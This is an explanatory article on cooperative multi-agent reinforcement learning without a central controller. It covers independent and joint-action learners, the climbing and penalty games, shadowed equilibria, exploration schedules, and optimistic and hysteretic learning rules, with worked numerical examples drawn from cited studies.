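# Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning without a central controller

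## What is the problem, and what does "no central controller" mean?

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of how several decision-makers, called agents, can learn by trial and error to act well together in one environment. The agents may be robots, traffic lights or generators on a power grid. Their designer cares about the total result, but often can't use the obvious method of letting one program see everything and command every agent. The links between agents may be slow or missing, and the number of combinations that a single program must consider grows exponentially with the number of agents. Much of the field therefore studies how well a team can do when each agent learns its own estimates of how good its actions are.

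Zeng, Matoses Gimenez and colleagues (2025) trained three small drones to carry one load on cables and bring it to a given position and orientation (*Decentralized Aerial Manipulation of a Cable-Suspended Load using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). Each drone can only pull on its own cable, so where the load goes depends on all three.

The standard terms of reinforcement learning apply directly to this case. The *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, including the position, orientation and velocities of the load and of every drone, plus the goal. An *action* is what one agent does at one time step. Here it is a desired acceleration and a desired rate of rotation, which a conventional flight controller turns into rotor speeds. After each step the environment returns a *reward*, a number that scores what just happened. Zeng and colleagues add up six terms: two for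 bringing the load close to its target position and orientation, one for keeping the drones' downwash off the load, and three that discourage abrupt changes of action, fast rotation and high thrust. A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to turn what it observes into an action, or into probabilities over actions. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. A reward t steps away has weight γ^t, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now.

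Each drone observes only part of the state: its own motion, the load, the goal and its own identity number. It doesn't see the other drones or exchange messages with them, so it can react to them only through what they do to the load. Central controllers for this task exist, but Zeng and colleagues object that for many of them the computation grows exponentially with the size of the team, and that they depend on global information and communication that real sensors and radio links often can't supply.

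### How one agent learns values

Many methods in this field rely on Q-values. A Q-value Q(s, a) estimates the discounted future reward that follows from taking action a in state s. Two standard textbook rules for learning Q-values from experience differ in a single term (e.g. Sutton and Barto, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2018).

Q-learning:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

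Sarsa:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

In both, the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′. The bracket is the gap between a fresh estimate and the old one, and the learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves. In Q-learning, a′ ranges over everything the agent could do next and the rule uses the best of these. In Sarsa, a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next. (The name spells out the data that the rule needs: state, action, reward, state, action.)

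Suppose the old estimate is 5, the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. In the next state, one action has value 10 and the other has value 2, and the agent tries the worse one to explore. Q-learning still uses the value of the better action, so its fresh estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and the Q-value rises to 5.5. Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent took, so its fresh estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, and the Q-value falls to 4.78.

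Q-learning estimates an action's value assuming the agent will act perfectly afterwards, while Sarsa bases its estimate on how the agent actually behaves, including its mistakes. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with a walker beside a cliff. Q-learning learns the short path along the edge, while Sarsa learns the longer path further inland because its estimates account for the random steps that sometimes take the agent off the edge. With several agents, the next action can also differ from the one the agent rates highest because something else chooses it.

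When the environment has only one state and each round stands alone, there is no next action to consider. The two rules then become the same, Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[r − Q(a)], which computes a running average of the rewards that followed action a. Many of the small examples in this literature use this single-state setting.

### Several agents and one objective

The multi-agent version is fairly similar. *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Su and Lu, 2024) defines a multi-agent Markov decision process with N agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a discount factor and a distribution over starting states. At each step, every agent i picks its own action a_i, and together these form the *joint action* **a** = (a_1, …, a_N). The probability of the next state, P(s′ | s, **a**), and each agent's reward, r_i, both depend on the joint action, so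 each agent is affected by actions it does not control.

The *global objective* is the expected discounted sum of everyone's rewards under the joint policy π:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} \sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t, s_{t+1})\Big]$$

An *optimal joint policy* is one that makes J as large as possible.

In the *shared-reward* setting, all agents receive the same reward r_i at every step. J is then N times the discounted sum of that common reward, so each agent has the same aim as the designer. The three drones work this way. In the *individual-reward* setting, each agent receives its own reward, and J adds them up. *Learning Multi-Humanoid Pickup and Transport via Decentralized Object-Centric Control* (Pandit, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which humanoid robots carry one object together. A robot earns reward for walking to its assigned part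 of the object, pressing its hands flat against the object, holding the object in the right place relative to its torso, and making the object follow the commanded motion. At the same moment, a partner in idle mode earns reward for standing still.

As Jiang and colleagues point out, a shared reward is formally a special case of individual rewards. The two settings still cause different problems. With a shared reward, agents have no conflict of interest, but there is a problem of *credit assignment*, which means working out how much each agent's action contributed to the common result. Individual rewards are more informative about an agent's own behavior, but they can reward an agent for an action even when its teammates lose more than it gains.

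The model so far lets every agent see the state, which the drones can't do. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore uses a harder model, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. Each agent gets only a local observation at each step, and since one observation may not reveal the state, its policy takes in the whole history of its own actions and observations. The number of possible policies grows very quickly with the number of steps. With two actions and two possible observations, an agent can face seven observation histories within three steps, which gives 2^7 = 128 deterministic policies, or 16,384 pairs of policies for a team of two. Within five steps, the number of pairs is 2^62, about 4.6 billion billion. Finding the best joint policy in this model is essentially a doubly exponential problem in the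 worst case, whereas the problem for a single agent that sees the full state is polynomial in the size of the system. Much of the theory of coordination avoids this difficulty by assuming that everyone sees the state, but coordination is still hard under that assumption.

Learning agents tend to stop changing when none of them has a reason to change alone, and that is not the same as reaching an optimum. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, show the difference in a game with one state, two agents and a shared reward. With illustrative numbers filled in, it looks like this:

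| | B plays b0 | B plays b1 |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays a0** | 10 | 0 |
| **A plays a1** | 0 | 5 |

Both (a0, b0) and (a1, b1) are Nash equilibria, but only (a0, b0) is optimal. At (a1, b1), the team's payoff falls from 5 to 0 if either agent switches alone, but rises to 10 if both switch.

Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012) note in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* that when the reward is shared, an optimal joint policy is always a Nash equilibrium. If one agent could gain by deviating from it, the whole team would gain, and the policy would not have been optimal. The danger is that the team settles on a worse equilibrium instead. With individual rewards, the best joint policy may not be an equilibrium, and there may be no good equilibrium to settle on. In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example, the outcome with the best total reward is not an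 equilibrium, because each prisoner does better by betraying the other.

### What an agent learns about its teammates

Researchers usually trace the simplest approach, independent Q-learning, to Tan's *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (1993). In its experiments, hunters on a grid chase prey that move at random. Each hunter runs ordinary one-step Q-learning on its own experience, and its state is only the relative position of the nearest prey in sight. Tan used these hunters as a baseline for others that shared sensations, experience or policies. Rewards were individual, so only the hunters involved in a capture received them. In the harder tasks, a capture took two hunters.

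Claus and Boutilier later introduced the field's names for two kinds of learner. An *independent learner* records only its own action and the resulting reward, and learns values Q_i(s, a_i) for its own actions. A *joint-action learner* also observes the other agents' actions, and learns values Q_i(s, **a**) for joint actions.

For an independent learner, the other agents are part of the environment. Jiang and colleagues write out what this means. Agent i experiences the transition probabilities

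$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})\; \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)$$

where a_{−i} stands for the actions of everyone else and π_{−i} for their policies. The true dynamics P never change. But P_i contains the teammates' policies, and the teammates are learning too, so from where agent i stands the same action leads to different results in different weeks of training. This drift is called *non-stationarity*. It removes the assumption of a fixed environment on which Q-learning's single-agent convergence proof depends, and it is one of several reasons why independent learners miscoordinate.

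A joint-action learner can keep the effects of its own action apart from those of its teammates' actions. It still has to choose without knowing what they are about to do. Claus and Boutilier have each such agent count how often every teammate has played each action in the past, treat the frequencies as probabilities, and rate its own action by the expected value

$$EV(a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} Q(a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \Pr(a_j)$$

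A joint-action learner is therefore not a central controller. It knows more than an independent learner does, and it commands nobody.

Learning values for joint actions takes much more memory than learning values for individual actions. Matignon and colleagues count the table entries for seven agents with six actions each. Seven independent learners together store 7 × 6 = 42 values per state. A table over joint actions has 6^7 = 279,936 values per state, and if each agent keeps its own copy, the team stores nearly two million. An eighth agent raises the independent learners' total to 48 and the size of a single joint table to 1,679,616. Neural networks can replace these tables, but they don't reduce the number of joint actions. Agents must also observe what their teammates do, and a robot that has to recognise those actions through a camera will often get them wrong.

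### Where a centre can enter

"No central controller" covers three properties, because a centre can compute the reward, learn the values, or choose the joint action, and a design may centralise any of these without the others.

Computing the reward is the easiest of the three to overlook. A shared reward is a single number about the whole team, so something has to measure the whole team to produce it. For the drones, the simulator they train in does this. Amato includes the joint reward among the things that every agent's algorithm observes even in decentralised training, so agents that exchange nothing with each other may still depend on a common signal. This matters less after training, because a trained agent's policy doesn't take the reward as an input. An individual reward can be purely local from the start. For example, a hunter can compute its own reward for catching its prey.

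The most common arrangement today is to learn values centrally, which is called *centralised training with decentralised execution*. Zeng and colleagues train their drones with a critic, a network that receives the full state and estimates how much reward the team can expect. After training they discard the critic, and each drone flies on its own observations. Pandit, Shrestha and Fern (2025), in *Multi-Quadruped Cooperative Object Transport*, give each of their four-legged robots its own critic, but training is still central because every critic receives the local inputs of all the robots. Another family of methods learns a Q-value for the joint action as a combination of per-agent Q-values, in the simplest case their sum, and each agent then acts on its own Q-values.

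The third possibility is a centre that chooses the joint action. If the centre also learns the values, the system is in effect one large agent with many bodies, which Amato calls centralised training and execution. An *arbitrator*, by contrast, learns no values and picks the joint action using the values that local learners report to it. This is nearly the reverse of centralised training with decentralised execution, where agents learn centrally and choose their actions locally.

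| Design | Computing the reward | Learning the values | Choosing the joint action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully decentralised learning | Central if the reward is shared, local if it is individual | Local | Local |
| Centralised training with decentralised execution | Usually central | Central | Local |
| Local learners with an arbitrator | Either | Local | Central |
| Centralised training and execution | Usually central | Central | Central |

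*Fully decentralised learning* here means that agents share no actions, experience or network parameters, either in training or in use, which is the strict definition Jiang and colleagues give. Many authors use "decentralised" more loosely. In *CALM*, Huo, Ricioppo and Lizzio (2026) describe a decentralised controller for three drones whose arms hold one basket, but they train it with a central critic, and in flight the drones exchange position estimates and a summed estimate of the force on the basket. The humanoids of Pandit and colleagues come closer to the strict definition. They don't communicate in use, and they train with an independent method that has no central critic. But every robot runs the same policy network, and an outside planner assigns each one its place on the object and switches it between idling and carrying.

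Usage diverges most over shared networks. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls training "centralized" when all agents update one Q-network, and "decentralized" when each agent uses independent Q-learning with its own network. Amato also counts a shared network as a central component, and adds that the standard implementations of independent learning with policy networks have one, so they aren't strictly decentralised. For "fully decentralised" methods in which neighbours communicate, he prefers the terms "distributed" or "networked". Even strictly decentralised methods usually rely on an unstated assumption that all agents run the same algorithm and update at the same time, which someone has to arrange before learning starts.

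## Why do learners that share one reward still fail to coordinate?

An agent can't tell from a shared reward which agent caused a bad result. Claus and Boutilier designed two small games in which this uncertainty is enough to keep learners away from the best joint action. In both games, two agents simultaneously choose one of three actions, and each receives the payoff in the table.

### The climbing game

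| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 1 plays c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best joint action is (a, a), worth 11. Suppose both agents begin by acting at random. If agent 1 is an independent learner, its Q-values approach the averages of the rows, which Matignon and colleagues work out:

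$$Q_1(a) = \tfrac{11-30+0}{3} = -6.33 \qquad Q_1(b) = \tfrac{-30+7+6}{3} = -5.67 \qquad Q_1(c) = \tfrac{0+0+5}{3} = 1.67$$

Only action a can earn the reward of 11, but it has the lowest average reward of agent 1's three actions. For agent 2, the column averages are −6.33 for a, −7.67 for b and 3.67 for c. As the agents explore less, both switch to c and earn 5.

The agents don't have to stay at (c, c), because it is not a Nash equilibrium. While agent 2 keeps playing c, agent 1 can earn 6 by switching to b. Once agent 1 plays b, agent 2 can earn 7 by switching to b too. Claus and Boutilier observed this climb from 5 to 6 to 7 in their runs, and it ends at (b, b), where neither agent gains by switching alone. To get from 7 to 11, both agents would have to switch to a in the same round, because the team gets −30 if only one does.

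If agent 2 plays a with probability p and splits the rest evenly between b and c, agent 1's expected reward is 26p − 15 for a and 2.5 − 2.5p for c. Action a has the higher expected reward only when p is above about 61%, and a partner acting at random plays it 33% of the time. Agent 2 is in a similar position, so neither agent learns to favor a unless the other already plays it often.

This is a *shadowed equilibrium*. Matignon and colleagues say that a joint policy shadows an equilibrium when some single-agent deviation from the equilibrium gives a lower reward than every single-agent deviation from that joint policy. The worst deviation from (a, a) or from (b, b) gives −30, while the worst deviation from (c, c) gives 0, so (c, c) shadows both equilibria without being one itself. Garrido-Merchán (*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, 2026) calls the same effect relative overgeneralisation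 and traces it to the spread of rewards. In his example, the action that leads to the optimum gives anything from −20 to 10, while the safest action gives between 0 and 4. Averaging over an unpredictable partner's choices therefore makes the better action look worse.

Policy-gradient methods, which store action probabilities and shift them in whichever direction raises the expected reward, have the same problem as methods that learn Q-values. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (2025) examines independent policy-gradient learners. With the original payoffs, the expected shift in most of its games points away from the optimum when the agents start from random policies. Its experiments concern a different difficulty, so they alter the payoffs to remove this one. In a foraging task, for example, they reduce the penalty for a failed attempt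 at cooperation from −0.1 to −0.015. Good results on the altered games are therefore not evidence that a method can escape a shadowed equilibrium.

### The penalty game

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays a** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **Agent 1 plays b** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays c** | k | 0 | 10 |

Here k is zero or negative. When k = 0, a and c each average 3.33 against a random partner, and b averages 0.67, so both agents correctly learn that a and c are better than b. But if one agent settles on a and the other on c, they earn nothing.

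When a game has two optimal joint actions, a central controller can pick either one and tell each agent its part. Garrido-Merchán points out that separate agents generally have no rule for choosing actions that match unless they share a tie-breaking convention or a random seed. A planner that treats the team as one agent computes the correct value for the game, but that value can't be used to predict whether separate agents will achieve it.

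In practice, learners often break such ties by chance. Claus and Boutilier ran a two-action game that gave a reward of 10 for matching and 0 otherwise. Under purely random play, each action's value converges to 5, so neither looks better. When agents favoured the actions that had brought higher rewards so far, independent learners coordinated quickly, reaching each of the two equilibria in about half of the 100 trials. If one agent happens to choose an action slightly more often, the matching action brings its partner a slightly higher average reward. The partner then chooses that action more often, which strengthens the first agent's preference.

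A heavy penalty makes this much harder because it also lowers the average payoff of the actions needed to reach either optimum. At k = −100, actions a and c each average −30 against a random partner, so b looks best, as it does whenever k is below −8. Claus and Boutilier found that the chance of reaching an optimum falls as the penalty grows.

Neural networks don't remove the difficulty. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) tested nine algorithms, six of which train centrally, on both games in episodes of 25 rounds. All nine earned essentially the maximum of 250 with k = 0, but only about 50 with k = −25 or lower, which is what a team gets by playing (b, b) every round. In the climbing game, playing (b, b) every round gives 175 (7 per round), and 11 per round gives 275. Average scores there ranged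 from 170 to 195. Independent Q-learning had the highest average, 195, so at least one of its five runs did better than (b, b).

### Five causes of miscoordination

Matignon and colleagues name five causes of miscoordination. The two games isolate two of them, shadowed equilibria and the choice among equally good equilibria. The other three (non-stationarity, random rewards and teammates' exploration) make it hard to interpret a change in reward. Suppose action b gave a reward of 7 in the last round and −30 in this one. An independent learner cannot tell from the reward alone which of the three caused the drop, but each calls for a different response. The learner should adapt if its partner changed its policy, ignore the result if the partner was exploring, and average the rewards if the environment is noisy.

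Removing non-stationarity wouldn't solve the coordination problem in the climbing game. As Garrido-Merchán notes, if every teammate kept a fixed policy, an agent that solved its own problem would find a best response to those teammates, but that response could still be the wrong action for the team. Action c is the best response to a partner who acts at random, and b is the best response to a partner who plays b. An agent can therefore solve its own problem perfectly and still help keep the team's reward at 7. Non-stationarity, which people often cite as the main obstacle for independent learners, is an incomplete explanation for these games.

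Random rewards cause trouble because a lucky draw looks like good coordination. In a partly random version of the climbing game, (b, b) pays one of two amounts with equal probability, averaging 7. If the amounts are 14 and 0, the highest reward an agent sees comes from b, not from a. Matignon and colleagues also extended the penalty game to larger teams. With fixed payoffs, plain Q-learning reached an optimum in every trial for teams of two to five agents. With random payoffs, it did so in 100% of trials with two agents, 98% with three, 6% with four and 10% with five. Noise wasn't the only change, however, because the inferior outcome pays 2 in the fixed version but either 12 or 6 in the random one, for an average of 9, just below the optimum's 10.

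Teammates' exploration gets worse with numbers. If each of n agents explores with probability ε, the probability that at least one of them explores in a given round is

$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If each agent explores with probability ε = 0.1, at least one agent explores in 19% of rounds in a team of two and in about 65% of rounds in a team of ten. The team of ten therefore does not carry out its learned joint policy in most rounds. To reduce the share of rounds with any exploration to 10%, each of the ten agents could explore only about 1% of the time, which makes learning slow. An agent can also mistake a teammate's exploration for a change of policy and adapt to it. Its teammates then adapt to that change, and the team can abandon a good joint policy even though no agent had a reason to leave it.

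An earlier paper asks which failures have to be absent for a team to succeed. Fulda and Ventura, in *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems* (2007), prove that a team of Q-learners behaves optimally under three conditions:

1. Each agent has learned a best response to the others.
2. No agent's best response rules out the joint action that it would most like to see, which they call maximal action shadowing.
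3. Only one joint action is best for everyone.

These conditions are sufficient for coordination. By the first two, each agent chooses an action that belongs to some best joint action. The agents agree on which joint actions are best, because Fulda and Ventura define a cooperative team that way. By the third condition there is only one best joint action, so the agents' choices combine to form it. The climbing game violates the second condition, and the penalty game with k = 0 violates the third. The conditions are not necessary, since the tie-breaking trials show that a team with several optima can still coordinate.

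### How much depends on the exploration schedule

Many of these experiments use *softmax* exploration, in which an agent picks each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where τ is the temperature. Choices are nearly random when the temperature is high, but as it falls the agent comes to choose the action with the highest Q-value almost always. Matignon and colleagues ran plain Q-learning on the penalty game with k = −100, in trials of 3,000 rounds, and varied only how the temperature fell. Each percentage is based on 1,000 trials. The third column follows from the temperature schedule.

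| Starting temperature | Multiplied each round by | Round at which it falls below 1 | Trials that reached an optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.9 | 81 | 0% |
| 5,000 | 0.99 | 848 | 61.7% |
| 5,000 | 0.995 | 1,700 | 84% |
| 5,000 | 0.997 | 2,835 | 96.6% |
| 5,000 | 0.998 | not within the trial | 73.4% |
| 500 | 0.995 | 1,240 | 85.3% |
| 100 | 0.995 | 919 | 84.8% |

Depending on the temperature schedule, the same learning rule in the same game goes from never succeeding to nearly always succeeding. The starting temperature hardly matters, since the three schedules with a factor of 0.995 all succeed in about 85% of trials. Success seems to depend on how many rounds the agents spend at temperatures where differences in payoff begin to influence their choices without yet fixing them. The success rate probably drops at 0.998 because the temperature is still about 12 when the trial ends, so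 the agents are still choosing fairly randomly between actions whose payoffs differ by around 10.

The learning rate is probably part of the reason the agents succeed even though actions a and c average −30 under random play. Matignon and colleagues set it to 0.9 here, so a Q-value mostly reflects the last reward rather than a long average. A pair of agents that happens to get a reward of 10 will then tend to repeat the actions that earned it.

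Even with the best schedule that Matignon and colleagues found by trial and error, plain Q-learning reached (a, a) in the climbing game in only 16% of 500 trials. The failure also occurs in games with more than one state. They tested a six-state game in which agent 1 first chooses between a safe route worth 7 and a better route on which both agents must then pick matching actions. With no penalty for a mismatch, plain Q-learning found the better route in all 200 trials. With a penalty of −100, it found the better route in 6% of trials and took the safe route in the other 94%. The agents in this game kept exploring at a constant rate, so their occasional random actions kept lowering the expected reward of the better route.

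A schedule that suits one game may fail in another, and a designer who doesn't know the payoffs can't tell in advance which schedule will work. Several modified learning rules exist partly to make learning less dependent on the schedule.

### Why it helps so little to see what teammates do

Ignorance of how rewards depend on the other learner's action seems to explain only a little of the failure. An independent learner lumps 11, −30 and 0 together under "action a", while a joint-action learner stores them separately. Claus and Boutilier found that joint-action learners were somewhat more likely to coordinate after a given number of rounds in the two-action matching game, but had the same trouble with penalties in the harder games.

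Learners that share one reward can still fail to coordinate because of how they choose actions. A joint-action learner in the climbing game soon learns that (a, a) pays 11, but it rates each of its own actions by expected value, given what its partner has played so far. If the partner has played each action a third of the time, the expected value of a is ⅓ × 11 + ⅓ × (−30) + ⅓ × 0 = −6.33. An independent learner gets the same number by averaging its rewards. The joint-action learner stores a value for every pair of actions, but it averages these into one value per action when it chooses. In the penalty game, two joint-action learners can therefore keep playing (b, b) even though both know it is inferior.

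Beliefs based on long experience also change slowly. In the climbing game, after one agent switches from c to b, its partner has to see b many times before its forecast is no longer based mainly on the earlier plays of c.

*Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026) separates what a team learns from how it uses that knowledge to act. Two predators chase two prey on a grid. In one version, the predators share a table of values for all 25 joint actions, but each picks its own action by averaging over what its partner might do. These predators coordinated no more than independent learners and took up to 18 steps longer to capture the prey. In another version, the predators learn the same kind of table but together carry out the highest-valued joint action. On a 5×5 grid with fast prey and unlimited stamina, this cut the capture time from 40.8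 steps to 23.7.

That was the only setting with a clear gain. On an 8×8 grid, acting on the best joint action made the predators 6 to 15% slower than averaging did. Atif and colleagues suggest a plausible reason that they did not test directly: values start at zero and most rewards are negative, so untried actions look good. On the larger grid, the predators had never tried their top-rated joint action in 80 to 94% of the situations they were in, compared with 14 to 27% on the small one. A predator could also catch prey alone, so this task depends less on teamwork than the climbing game does.

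Central training can fail in the same way. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares agents that each train with their own critic to agents that train with a central critic, which evaluates joint actions. In 50 runs of the climbing game per method, both kinds of agent settled on (c, c). The central critic can distinguish joint actions that earn 11 from those that earn −30, but each agent still adjusts its policy according to how its own action does on average against the partner's current behavior.

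### Larger teams on a crowded grid

Having many learners doesn't by itself prevent coordination. Matignon and colleagues trained 270 independent learners, each controlling one small actuator on a surface, to push an object to a goal. After 300 trials, learners using plain Q-learning coordinated well enough to get it there in about 20 steps, though the ideal is 3. At most 16 actuators touch or border the object at any moment, so only those have to coordinate.

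In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yamaguchi (2025) trained agents to move towards a single goal on square grids, varying the grid size and crowding. The grids were 8, 16, 24 or 32 cells wide, and agents filled between about 3% and 50% of the cells, so the number of agents ranged from 2 to 288. Yamaguchi ran 19 conditions, leaving out the largest grid at 50% because it needed too much computation, and trained each for up to 1,500 episodes with 50 random seeds. Yamaguchi measured the share of test episodes in which every agent reached the goal, and a stability index, which is a proxy for non-stationarity based on how much the errors in the agents' value estimates vary during training.

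Coordination appeared on small grids with few agents. As density rose, the success rate dropped sharply towards zero on every grid size, and at a fixed density it fell as the grid grew. Yamaguchi divides the conditions into three regimes:

- **Coordinated and stable.** With 16 agents on the 16-wide grid (6% density), agents soon learned to arrive close together in time, and joint arrivals rose smoothly.
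- **Fragile.** With 18 agents on the 24-wide grid (3% density), coordination repeatedly formed and collapsed.
- **Jammed.** With 144 agents on the 24-wide grid (25% density), arrivals stayed spread out and coordination did not recover.

The broad pattern is believable, but the stronger claims are less certain. Yamaguchi describes a "double ridge" between the regimes and likens the result to a phase transition in physics. The ridge comes from plotting each condition's distance from a reference point at the 60th percentile of both measures. Very good and very bad conditions both lie far from that point, so a path from one to the other will tend to cross any given contour twice. The success measure may also exaggerate the collapse. Training episodes end once the team's total reward reaches 0.8 per agent. A large team can reach that threshold with a few members still on the way, whereas a team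 of two needs both to arrive. If the test episodes stop by the same rule, large teams will fail a test that requires everyone to arrive.

The setting also differs from the two matrix games. All agents train one shared network from pooled experience, so learning isn't fully decentralised, and each agent appears to be rewarded individually for reaching the goal. The failures therefore look more like congestion than a shadowed equilibrium.

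Yamaguchi attributes the regimes to "kernel drift", another name for the non-stationarity that teammates' learning causes. The main evidence is a test on the two smaller grids that removed the agents' identity numbers, so that they all followed exactly the same policy. The three regimes disappeared, and success no longer varied with density. Yamaguchi concludes that small differences between agents drive the drift. But removing identity numbers only makes the agents' transition probabilities equal at any given moment. The shared policy still changes throughout training, so the effects of an agent's actions can still drift.

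## Can a learner compensate for teammates it cannot observe?

An independent learner can't observe its teammates' actions, but it can make assumptions about them. Suppose an agent in the climbing game has learned that action a gives a reward of 11, then plays a and gets −30. Its partner may have been exploring, or may not have learned its part of the joint action yet. If the partner will eventually learn to play well, the −30 is poor evidence of the reward a will bring by then. The agent can therefore give less weight to low rewards and full weight to high ones. Several learning rules do this, and they differ mainly in how much weight they give to low rewards.

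### The optimistic rule

Lauer and Riedmiller took the idea to its limit in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (2000). Write y for the fresh estimate that Q-learning computes after each step, y = r + γ max Q_i(s′, a′). In their rule, *distributed Q-learning*, an agent raises its Q-value to y if y is higher, and otherwise leaves it alone:

$$Q_i(s,a_i) \leftarrow \max\big(Q_i(s,a_i),\; y\big)$$

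The agent can never lower a value, so all values must start low. In a game with one state, each Q-value is then the best reward the agent has ever received for that action. In the climbing game, agent 1 ends up with 11 for a, 7 for b and 5 for c, and agent 2 with 11, 7 and 6, so both choose a.

Li, Bao and Gao (2025), in *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is A Context Modeling Problem*, put the difference in terms of joint-action values. A plain Q-learner averages them over what its teammates currently do. An optimistic learner takes the maximum over what they could do:

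$$Q_i(s,a_i) = \max_{a_{-i}} Q^*(s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

Agents with correct optimistic values can still fail to coordinate when several joint actions are equally good. In the penalty game, a and c both have a best reward of 10, so one agent could pick a while the other picks c. Lauer and Riedmiller therefore extended the rule so that an agent changes its preferred action only when another action has a strictly higher value. If (a, a) is the first pair to earn 10, both agents receive that reward in the same round, so both switch to a. When (c, c) later earns 10 as well, both agents keep a because the value of c is only equal.

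With both parts in place, distributed Q-learning provably finds an optimal joint policy in deterministic environments, where a given joint action in a given state always has the same result. It also doesn't need a carefully tuned exploration schedule. A teammate's random action can't lower any value, so the agents can keep exploring at a constant rate without damaging what they have learned.

### Why random rewards break it

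An optimistic learner in effect attributes every lower-than-expected reward to a teammate's action. If rewards are random, some low rewards are due to chance, and the learner should count those when it estimates the value of its own action.

In the partly random climbing game, where (b, b) gives a reward of 14 or 0, the agents record 14 for b and 11 for a, and never revise either number. Matignon and colleagues found that distributed Q-learning reached the optimum in only 7% of 500 trials. The agents must never have drawn the 14 in those trials, since one such draw puts b ahead permanently. More experience makes the problem worse, because a recorded maximum can only rise towards the luckiest outcome, whereas an average gets more accurate as rewards accumulate.

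Random transitions cause the same error in games with several states. If an action leads to a good state one time in ten, an optimistic learner values the action as if it always did. That inflated value then enters y for earlier states, so the error spreads backwards.

### Partial optimism

Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat proposed *hysteretic Q-learning* in 2007 as a compromise. The agent uses one learning rate, α, to raise a value and a smaller one, β, to lower it:

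$$Q_i(s,a_i) \leftarrow \begin{cases} Q_i(s,a_i) + \alpha\,[\,y - Q_i(s,a_i)\,] & \text{if } y \ge Q_i(s,a_i)\\ Q_i(s,a_i) + \beta\,[\,y - Q_i(s,a_i)\,] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With β = α this is plain Q-learning. With β = 0 the agent never lowers a value, as in distributed Q-learning.

An agent values action *a* at 11 and action *b* at 7. If it plays *a* just as its partner makes a mistake, the reward is −30, which is 41 below its previous estimate for *a*.

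- A plain Q-learner with a rate of 0.1 lowers the value by 4.1, to 6.9.
- A hysteretic learner with a downward rate of 0.01 lowers it by 0.41, to 10.59.
- A distributed Q-learner keeps it at 11.

One mistake is enough to make the plain Q-learner prefer b. The hysteretic learner would need 11 such mistakes in a row.

The same two rates also change what the agent learns from a partner who acts at random. A hysteretic value settles around the point where the expected rise per round equals the expected fall. For agent 1 in the climbing game, this gives the following values:

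| Agent 1's action | Average reward (plain) | Balance point (hysteretic) | Best reward (distributed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | −6.33 | 6.67 | 11 |
| b | −5.67 | 4.76 | 7 |
| c | 1.67 | 4.17 | 5 |

The hysteretic ranking is correct, and it is the exact reverse of the ranking by averages. But in the partly random game, the balance point for b rises to 6.13 because the occasional 14 raises it faster than the zeros lower it. This shrinks a's lead over b from 1.9 to about 0.5, which is small enough for ordinary fluctuations to reverse.

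*Lenient learning*, which Panait, Sullivan and Luke proposed in *Lenient Learners in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (2006), changes the degree of optimism over time. Early in training, teammates mostly act at random and low rewards are a poor guide. Later, the teammates have settled and an accurate average is more useful. Each action has a temperature T(a) that falls every time the agent chooses it. In a common form of the rule, the agent always learns from a result that is better than expected, and ignores a worse one with probability

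$$\ell(a) = 1 - e^{-\kappa T(a)}$$

where κ is a constant. At first ℓ is close to 1 and the agent behaves like a distributed Q-learner. As T(a) approaches 0, it becomes a plain Q-learner. The designer now has two schedules to tune, one for leniency and one for exploration, and each affects the right setting of the other. Matignon and colleagues left lenient learners out of their comparison for this reason.

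*Recursive frequency maximum Q-value* learning, or recursive FMQ, tries to measure how much optimism an action deserves. The agent keeps three numbers per action: an ordinary running average Q(a), the highest reward so far Q_max(a), and an estimate F(a) of how often the action earns that highest reward. A new record sets F(a) to 1. After that, F(a) moves a small step towards 1 whenever the action matches its record and towards 0 whenever it doesn't. The agent chooses between actions by the score

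$$E(a) = (1 - F(a))\,Q(a) + F(a)\,Q_{\max}(a)$$

An action's score is close to its maximum reward if it earns that reward nearly every time, and close to its average reward if the maximum was a fluke.

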